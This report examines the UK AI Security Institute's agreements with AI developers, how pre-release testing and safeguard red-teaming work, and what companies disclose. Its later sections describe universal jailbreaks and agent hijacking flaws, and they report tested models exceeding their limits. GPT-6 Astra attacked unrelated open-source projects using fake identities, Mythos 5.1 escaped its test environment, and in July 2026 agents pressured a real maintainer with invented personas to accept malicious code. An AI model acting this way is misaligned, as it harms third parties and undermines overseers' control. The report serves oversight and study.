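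OpenAI's memorandum followed on 21 July 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has a section on exchanging technical information, but its wording is weaker. OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce risks, which "may include" expanding the company's existing partnership with the institute to add joint safety research, work on safeguards and a new programme for sharing technical information. Because of the word "may", OpenAI could do none of these things and still comply with the text. The section does not mention testing.

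Google DeepMind's memorandum goes furthest. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, and Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published on 11 December. The company will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" as part of joint research on safety, security and society's resilience to AI. It will also share more information on what its models can do and how they affect the world, including signs that AI progress is speeding up.

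The Google DeepMind memorandum is the only one of the three that mentions the institute's access to models. It calls this access "priority" but does not define the word, which could mean access before the public, access before other outside testers, or just faster technical help. The memorandum also offers British scientists "priority access" to tools such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext, so the term does not necessarily mean access before release.

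The memorandum came less than four months after the parliamentarians' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The parliamentarians had asked Google to name every government tester and say when each ran its tests, but the memorandum requires neither.

Microsoft's partnership dates from 5 May 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and on how conversational AI systems interact with users in sensitive contexts.

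Microsoft's announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, covers "new agreements" with both the US center and the UK institute. Microsoft promises in the introduction "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models", but its description of the UK agreement mentions only research. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the UK institute will test Microsoft's models before release or mainly help develop better tests. Microsoft argues for involving governments because testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with.

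### The commercial clauses

The commercial parts of the three memoranda are longer and more concrete than the security parts.

Anthropic and DSIT agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They also planned to look for ways to use AI in science, secure the supply chain for advanced AI, and support start-ups and universities. Anthropic would contribute its Economic Index, which contains data on how people use its models, so that the government could study AI's effects on the economy.

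OpenAI's memorandum covers the use of AI throughout government and the private sector, possibly including justice, defence and education. OpenAI might also take part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has designated for data centres. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* reported that the company was also expected to expand its London office.

Google DeepMind may lend engineers to government departments, and it will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer with Google's cloud business. It will also try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The company and DSIT will support automated laboratories in the UK. Fortune (2025) described one planned laboratory in which Gemini would direct the research and robots would make and analyse hundreds of materials a day.

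The Microsoft announcements contain no commercial terms for the UK. The Microsoft partnership is also the only one of the four that the institute announced as its own rather than as part of a wider government deal.

### What the texts leave out

The table compares the terms that matter most for testing.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government party | DSIT | DSIT | Technology secretary, for the Crown | AI Security Institute |
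| Text published | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal status | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding | Not stated |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months | Not stated |
| Institute's access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Priority technical access" | Joint testing, without details |
| Approval of published findings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

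**Timing.** None of the memoranda provides for the institute to receive models before release, or sets how far in advance it should receive them. According to an MP's question to the government, Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3, which was released before the company's memorandum was published. So early access does not depend on the memorandum, which does not guarantee that such access will continue.

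The memoranda do not distinguish between the public version of a model and a version with reduced safeguards, although testers need both. The institute has sometimes received much more than the memoranda describe. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, including configurations the public could not use (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

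The memoranda do not say whether the institute may publish what it finds, whether the company may review a draft, or who decides if they disagree. Microsoft promises that "we will share what we learn", but this could mean general lessons about testing rather than results for its own models.

**Use of the findings.** The companies also do not promise to fix what the institute finds. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, including some that could let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic released the models anyway, and called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" for models this capable. The exchange, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, does not establish what Anthropic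 changed before the launch, but its memorandum did not require it to change anything.

All three memoranda describe themselves as "voluntary, not legally binding". A company that withholds a model therefore faces no penalty under them, and none of them requires it to give a reason or tell the public.

### The refusals of September 2026

The last of these omissions became relevant when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before launching it on 1 September 2026. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

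Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This does not show why the restriction had to cover a government tester. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also limited the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected US organisations after a US government review, and the institute had still been able to test it.

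UK officials told the Financial Times privately that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The Cabinet Office was milder in public, where a spokesperson told ITPro that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The spokesperson did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its memorandum, which would have been hard to argue because the text does not promise access.

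Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, and affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September, according to ITPro. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the US had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

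The administration soon withdrew the request, and American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Both the interruption and its end came from decisions in Washington. The UK's memoranda with the companies do not cover cases where another government asks a company not to cooperate, and even if they did, a non-binding text could hardly have outweighed a request from the White House.

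### Whether separate testing agreements exist

The memoranda may not be the documents that govern testing. A developer is unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without written rules on confidentiality and security. OpenAI also said in September 2024, ten months before its memorandum, that it had formalised an agreement with the UK institute.

The memoranda allow for such documents. Each is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, and Google DeepMind's version extends this to "existing or future" ones. "Without prejudice" is a standard legal phrase meaning that the memorandum would not override a binding agreement, but it does not show that one exists.

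Other evidence suggests that any testing agreements leave the companies free to refuse access. In January 2025 the government said it was still working to secure access agreements with developers. Later that year the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". A voluntary collaboration could still involve a binding contract, such as one that protects a company's secrets but lets it decide which models to supply.

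The most likely explanation is that the institute has written terms with at least some developers, covering confidentiality and perhaps publication, but no general right to receive models. No such terms appear to be public. Until the government releases them or someone obtains them through a freedom of information request, outsiders cannot know whether a company has agreed to more than is in its memorandum, or whether it can veto a report.

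### The research memorandum with Google DeepMind

The government's memorandum with Google DeepMind covers a wide range of policy. On the same day as that memorandum, the company and the institute announced a separate one for research, which covers the work of scientists on both sides.

In Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write that the company and the institute had worked together on testing since November 2023 and were now adding more fundamental research. The company will share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute, and staff from both will publish joint reports. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also lists joint publications and describes the sharing of data and ideas as mutual.

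The company lists three research areas:

- **Monitoring a model's reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers want to know whether reading these steps can reveal that a model is pursuing something it should not.
- **Social and emotional effects.** A model can follow its instructions correctly and still harm a user's wellbeing. The company calls this "socioaffective misalignment".
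- **Economic effects.** The researchers will simulate real work tasks, have experts check and score them, and sort them by features such as complexity. They hope this will help predict how AI will affect jobs.

The institute's announcement names only the reasoning and economic work among its "initial" areas.

In a test, the institute examines a company's product and reaches its own judgement, whereas in joint research the two are co-authors who choose the questions and interpret the results together. Joint research can produce knowledge that neither would gain alone, because the company has the models and the institute has expertise from across government. It also makes publication an explicit aim, which the government's memorandum does not.

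A joint paper is not an independent check, because Google DeepMind would presumably have a say in how it described any serious weakness the researchers found in Gemini. Neither announcement includes the text of the memorandum or explains what happens if only one side wants to publish. Readers would also need to know whether the institute's staff who write papers with the company take part in testing its models.

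### Testing companies while courting them

Until July 2026 DSIT housed the institute, sought investment from AI companies and promoted their products in public services. These tasks can conflict, because a critical test result could embarrass a company that supplies the government or discourage one that is considering a data centre in the UK. Ministers therefore have a reason to delay or soften critical results. It is also harder for them to complain when a company refuses access, because the companies know that the government wants their investment as well as their models.

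Some of these companies also have commercial ties to the government. ITPro reported that by July 2025 civil servants could choose between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in Redbox, a government tool for summarising and redrafting documents. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic says the project builds on its memorandum.

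In February 2026 OpenAI also pledged about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, an institute programme that funds research on keeping advanced AI under human control, and Microsoft pledged a further sum. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) puts the project's total funding at over £27 million, so OpenAI's share is about a fifth. The money supports research grants, not tests of OpenAI's models, but a tester that receives both research money and model access from a company has more reason to stay on good terms with it.

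UKAI, a trade body for the British AI industry, complained that Kyle paid too much attention to big technology companies. Rory Bathgate wrote in ITPro in July 2025 that the memoranda had opened the way to investment in the UK's AI infrastructure but that no company had yet followed through. OpenAI, one of the government's testing partners, later pulled out of a planned data-centre campus, citing regulation and high energy costs, according to The Straits Times.

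Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected to a different overlap. Matt Clifford, the government's representative for the Bletchley summit, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research. She called this a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to Kanishka Narayan dated 4 September. She asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. Her complaint was about ARIA, not the institute, but the question of whether some conflicts are too serious to manage this way also applies to a department.

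The memoranda contain the government's most direct answer on procurement. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts have one awkward sentence: "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions." Under Google DeepMind's clearer text, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that could create an "organisational conflict of interest" in future procurement. DSIT also intended to follow procurement law, which applies whether or not the memorandum is binding.

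This clause protects Google DeepMind's competitors from unfair treatment, but it does not protect the testing, because it does not address whether a company's role as a supplier or investor may influence what the institute publishes about that company's models.

Kyle said he would "plead guilty" to meeting technology companies more than his predecessor had, 28 times in six months, but would not apologise because "that is my job". This defence addresses the complaint about meetings but does not explain why the same minister should also be responsible for the institute that tests the companies' models.

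DSIT argued more broadly that security and growth support each other. In its February 2025 press release, the department expected the renamed institute to "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". This makes some sense, since people are more likely to use tested products. But if the government expects testing to increase confidence, it may be reluctant to publish results that reduce that confidence.

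Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, defended the cooperative approach in his September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted by Mint. He credited the institute's "trusted relationships" with giving it access to models that represent major advances across the industry. Without legal powers, the institute has to persuade companies, and a wider partnership may help it do so. However, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 despite having the oldest of the memoranda, which weakens the argument.

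The reorganisation of July 2026 only partly separated these tasks. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over much of the support for industry. But the Cabinet Office, which now houses the institute, also took charge of AI adoption in the public sector, so one department still both tests AI and promotes its use. Narayan, the minister for AI, holds posts in both departments, according to the address on Onwurah's letter.

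Raconteur reported that the Cabinet Office also shares control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund with the business department. The fund has invested in Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet. The government therefore has a financial interest in one Alphabet company while it tests another's models.

Having the institute near the centre of government has advantages. After it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in late November 2026, he committed to pushing for major safeguards before the G20 summit he is due to host in November 2027, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. A more independent body might have found it harder to get his attention. The letter was not the only cause, as a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had also alarmed him.

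No public evidence shows that commercial interests have changed a test or stopped a report, and some evidence suggests they have not. In the summer of 2026, when Anthropic was already working on the GOV.UK assistant, the institute published a critical account of how Mythos 5 had behaved in its cyber tests. Weeks later, Anthropic withheld the next Mythos model. No public evidence connects the two decisions, but the institute could not make the company explain why it withheld the model.

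## Safeguard testing with OpenAI and Anthropic, and what the companies report of it

In 2025 both institutes tested the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had built into their products. The companies gave them internal documents, unfinished safeguards and regular contact with engineers, much more access than the institutes described in their joint reports of 2024. Unlike in 2024, neither institute appears to have published a report of its own. Most of what the public knows comes from two company posts of 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

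### OpenAI's protections against biological misuse

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and the August release of GPT-5. These safeguards work in layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, separate monitor models check the conversation, and the company can ban accounts that repeatedly trigger the monitors.

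The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many different harmful requests. To help them, OpenAI provided:

- reduced-safeguard versions of its models;
- prototypes of safeguards that the public could not use;
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of its monitor models;
- set-ups with particular protections switched off, including account bans, so that testers could examine the others separately.

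Staff from the two sides met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again.

The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The reports led OpenAI to change the product's software, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain its filters. OpenAI also closed gaps that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering a monitor. OpenAI does not say how serious each weakness was or whether it fixed them all.

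OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives more detail about one of them. The institute had found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI wrote that it "is being patched". OpenAI therefore seems to have released GPT-5 before finishing the repair. The September post does not mention whether the company finished it later.

OpenAI argues that anyone developing this attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account. This is plausible, but the institute worked with account bans switched off, so the test showed the warnings but not that a ban would have followed. An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that risk in the card and says it takes measures against it.

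OpenAI also reports the institute's overall view that the full set of safeguards became "substantially strengthened" during the work. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques. That overall view is a comparison with the safeguards' earlier state and doesn't establish whether they are now good enough. The institute had also helped to improve them, so it was partly judging the results of its own advice.

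### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The US center tested whether an outsider could take control of ChatGPT Agent while someone was using it. The center's staff used early access from OpenAI to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version.

The center's staff found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

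This is the best-documented case in which one of these arrangements made a product safer, since OpenAI describes the flaws, the success rate and the speed of the repair. But OpenAI does not say when the flaws were discovered, how long users of the released product may have been exposed before the repair, or whether anyone else had found the flaws.

### Anthropic's filters

Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. The work began with consultations and became continuous over about a year. The institutes examined several versions of the system on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and they kept finding weaknesses afterwards.

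Anthropic gave testers models with every level of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. It also gave them documents on the safeguards' design, known weaknesses and the exact rules on prohibited requests. Testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew how close each attempt had come to succeeding. The two sides were in contact every day during critical phases.

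Anthropic describes five kinds of finding, most of which involve hidden instructions or disguised requests. It fixed some of the weaknesses directly. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The institutes had recently built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak until it worked well. Anthropic wrote only that it was using the result to improve its safeguards, so that jailbreak may still have worked when the post appeared.

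Anthropic gives no total, so nobody can compare its record with OpenAI's dozen or more reports. It also credits the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute made them. (Red-teamers are testers who play the part of an attacker.)

Anthropic says the tests took place under its "respective agreements" with the two institutes. The UK agreement could be the February 2025 memorandum or a separate, unpublished testing agreement.

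### What the institutes added

The AI Security Institute published a short statement on the same day as the companies. It confirmed that both companies had supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and it referred readers to the companies' websites for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed on 25 September. It credits the US center's work with "concrete security improvements" and also refers readers to the companies.

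These statements make the posts somewhat more credible, because both institutes knew what they had found and a serious falsehood in a post they recommended would have embarrassed them too. But readers cannot tell from a recommendation what a company left out, and in 2025 the public saw the institutes' feedback only through the companies' accounts of it.

### System cards as the public record

Most findings that become public appear in the developers' system cards. No common rule sets out what a card must include about government tests, and the amount of information varies greatly.

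The GPT-5 system card has two paragraphs on the institutes. OpenAI writes there that the US center had early access to the model under a "newly signed, updated agreement" that covers tests before and after release, so the company had revised its 2024 terms by August 2025. Both institutes tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities and its safeguards. The paragraphs summarise the UK institute's jailbreak findings but give no results from the US center.

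OpenAI gave more detail about other testers in the same card. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 80 hours on its attacks over one week. A group of 19 biology specialists worked for about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which OpenAI considered practically useful for developing weapons. OpenAI gave neither the hours nor the number of jailbreaks for the institutes.

The next table compares the companies' main accounts of the institutes' tests. For the two system cards, it covers the passages that describe those tests.

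| | GPT-5 card, August 2025 | OpenAI post, September 2025 | Anthropic post, September 2025 | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes named | Both | Both | Both | UK institute, on alignment and monitoring |
| Version tested | GPT-5's reasoning model, with prototype safeguards | Reduced-safeguard models, prototype safeguards and the released agent | Unprotected to fully protected models | "Astra", with no version given |
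| Length of testing | Not stated | May to August (UK), July (US) | About a year in total | "Limited" |
| Findings | Short summary for the UK, none for the US | Summary with some figures | Summary without totals | Detailed summary with figures |
| Approval by the institute | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these accounts reproduces an institute's report. The companies publish paraphrased findings without saying whether the institute wrote the paraphrase, checked it or saw it only after publication.

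Other cards from 2026 differ in how clearly they separate each tester's results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 puts the US center's and the UK institute's cyber tests under separate headings, so readers can at least see who ran which tests. The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, lists the UK institute's test on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, alongside five of Anthropic's own evaluations. Anthropic then draws a single conclusion from "testing", that the model is more capable than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Mythos 5. Readers of the summary can't tell whether the institute's results alone support that conclusion.

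The summary of the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is even vaguer. Anthropic reports that "a partner" saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident "low severity". The partner was presumably not the UK institute, which Anthropic had left out of pre-release testing, but it could have been a US government body or a private company. Without the partner's name, readers cannot ask it whether it agrees with the rating.

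Anthropic also lists both institutes as outside evaluators of its models on a standing web page about its voluntary commitments. This partly fulfils the Seoul promise to explain how governments take part. But Anthropic writes only that the institutes have tested "our models", without specifying which models or when.

OpenAI has proposed a stricter standard than its own cards meet. In OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company lists what outside assessments increasingly need to disclose:

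- the system tested;
- the tools and test software available to it;
- the methods used to draw out its abilities;
- the resources available;
- the checks that validated the results.

The GPT-5 passage on the institutes covers little of this beyond naming the model. The Astra card covers more, describing the UK institute's test set-up and its weaknesses, but it omits the exact model version and how long the testing lasted. The list also leaves out who approved the published text, which matters most when the company being tested also publishes it.

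Outsiders can at least study the system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It examines how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not how the models behave. Researchers can find gaps and contradictions this way, but they would need the institutes' records to check whether a summary is accurate.

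### The findings on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, contains the most detailed of these accounts, as well as findings that reflect badly on the model.

The UK institute tested whether Astra would go beyond its instructions when it got stuck. It gave the model difficult cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk. In some runs Astra attacked open-source software projects unrelated to the task and used fake identities to deceive their developers.

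Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The institute was unsure how much this proved, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated and then acted outside their limits. The institute was running further experiments to settle the point. In a separate test, it found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being told to.

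In a second set of tests, the institute examined how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. Astra followed instructions about how to write that reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitoring, and it ran out of time for tests in which the model works as an agent.

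OpenAI does not say how much time the institute had, but it reports in the same card that Apollo Research, a private tester, had three days with a "near-final" version.

OpenAI opens the card with seven points about safety. In the fifth, it warns that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which is consistent with the UK institute's findings and unflattering to OpenAI. In the third, it describes Astra as better at "staying within its authorized scope" without mentioning the institute's 60 runs, which first appear in the eighth chapter.

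The launch announcement is more one-sided. In it, OpenAI reports that Astra exceeded its limits in 0% of cases in the company's own test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out that the announcement omits the independent findings. Socket sells software security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check the omission by comparing the two documents.

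Both results can be correct because the tests differed. OpenAI planted two tempting targets inside the test environment, while the institute simulated an open internet connection. OpenAI warns in the card that its result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit in practice. The announcement reports the zero but omits this warning.

### Whether confidentiality buys deeper access

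Both companies argue that testers find more when they have more access. Anthropic says that deeper access leads to "more sophisticated vulnerability discovery", and OpenAI says that continuing work can achieve more than a single test before release. Neither says that it gave this access in return for confidentiality. But a company has an obvious reason to withhold the design of its safeguards from a tester that might publish it, and a published jailbreak would help attackers until the company fixed it.

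The record fits this argument. In 2024 the institutes had a limited period with each model and published long reports. In 2025 they had months of access and published almost nothing, but their work led to more specific improvements. However, two years is little evidence, and the type of work also changed. The 2024 reports were mainly about what the models could do, while the 2025 tests looked for ways to get past the safeguards, which are more dangerous to describe.

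One objection is that the tested company controls how the results are reported. It can mislead readers without writing anything false, by choosing which weaknesses to describe, leaving out the total number and putting a flattering figure in the announcement. The companies' posts of September 2025 both present the testing as a success, and neither lists the weaknesses that remained. An institute that depends on the company for access to its next model may also hesitate to correct an accurate but incomplete account.

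The Astra card counts against the strongest version of this objection, because OpenAI published unwelcome findings along with the institute's doubts about them. The text explains what the tests could not show so carefully that the institute may well have supplied or negotiated it. If so, the institute had some influence over the card's contents, but evidently not enough to get its main finding into the opening summary or the announcement.

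The companies also withhold more than the need for confidentiality justifies. Attack methods and safeguard designs need protection, but there is mostly no need to hide the number and severity of weaknesses, the version tested, the dates or the share already fixed. OpenAI published the approximate number of UK reports, the success rate of the US attack and the time it took to fix the flaws, with no obvious harm to its security. Anthropic could presumably have done the same. Companies have good reason to delay mentioning a weakness, but only until they have fixed it.

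An institute could vouch for a company's public account even where details must stay secret. OpenAI says the safeguards chapter of the Astra card summarizes a longer internal report and leaves out information that could help attackers. The company's leadership used the internal report in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient for release. A government tester who had read both could confirm that the summary was fair without revealing anything in the internal report.

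For the 2025 safeguard tests, readers have only what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose. In 2026 the UK institute published its own reports on some models, which readers can compare with the companies' versions.

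## The UK institute's own reports on 2026 models

Between April and December 2026, the AI Security Institute published several reports under its own name on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The reports give success rates, numbers of attempts and the weaknesses of each test, and one describes a serious failure of the institute's controls. But they cover only cyber abilities and behaviour in cyber tests, and contain little about the terms on which the companies supplied the models.

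### What the institute promises to publish

The institute has not committed to publishing any particular result. In 2024 it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results. By October 2026 it described its blog as a place where it shares "many of our tools, findings, and organisational updates". Both phrases let the institute choose what to publish, and neither sets a deadline or covers what happens if a developer objects.

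Some results reach the public only in combined form. The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the report would be published regularly and improve transparency. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak within minutes in one generation of models and after several hours in a later one, but they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. DSIT said that protection varied across companies but did not rank them. Such results show where the technology is heading, but they don't help anyone decide whether to trust a particular model.

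The institute calls itself an independent evaluator, and it reports findings without judging whether a model should be released. DSIT said the trends report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The institute's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview ends with advice to organisations on protecting their networks, and in it the institute gives no opinion on whether Anthropic should release the model.

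A February 2024 post by the institute covered how it selects models, and its 2026 reports show the results. The institute concentrates on the most capable models, compares them with earlier ones and builds harder tests when models solve the old ones. It also tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's consent. In July 2026 it found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That month it and the US center jointly published an assessment of a third, Kimi K3. The US center had stopped publishing its own assessments in June. The UK institute's April, May and August reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models don't explain why it reported on those models and not others.

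### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The institute had tested the model before deployment and published the results within two weeks of the announcement in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The institute began with capture-the-flag challenges, a kind of test it had also run in 2024. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, but a real attacker has to combine many steps across several computers.

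The institute had therefore built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview got ten attempts, each using up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

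Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck on the network's office computers, so the result shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. The test ranges had no human defenders and few defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. It also expected the model to score higher with a larger budget, since the model was still making progress when it reached the limit.

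A month later, the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which included results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview it had received (a version saved later in the model's development). This checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six completions of "The Last Ones" could easily be chance. Completing "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement, because no model had done it before.

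A company can give testers an early checkpoint, receive a reassuring report and then deploy a stronger version under the same name. In this case, the institute kept its access and reported the change, but no published term required Anthropic to supply the newer version.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete "The Last Ones". The institute published its report on the model on 30 April, according to Digital Today. In that report, GPT-5.5 completed the test in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May the institute changed the figure to three in ten without explaining why. Mythos Preview's score on expert tasks also changed, from 73% in the April report on that model to 68.6% in the report on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% in the latter report. More attempts or a different set of tasks could explain such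 changes, but outsiders would need the run records to find out.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on many cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The institute gave both models the same tests, and its results support the first point. The second is weaker evidence of exaggeration, since the public version of a model has safeguards and attackers need time to learn how to use it.

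The May report also measures the length of task a model can complete. The institute estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

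The tests had become too easy to show how far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the earlier trend. The suite contained only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with those of older models. AISI acknowledged that it could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

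### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents in a cyber evaluation had spent up to three days acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. It published its account on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) confirms the date.

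The evaluation was meant to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions that the institute had not authorised, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
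| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 behaved this way in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of a single line of activity. The table therefore can't show how often either model would behave this way on a new task.

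In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's volunteer maintainers to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Other attempts to reach real people also failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. It acknowledged that several attempts failed only narrowly, because someone was alert.

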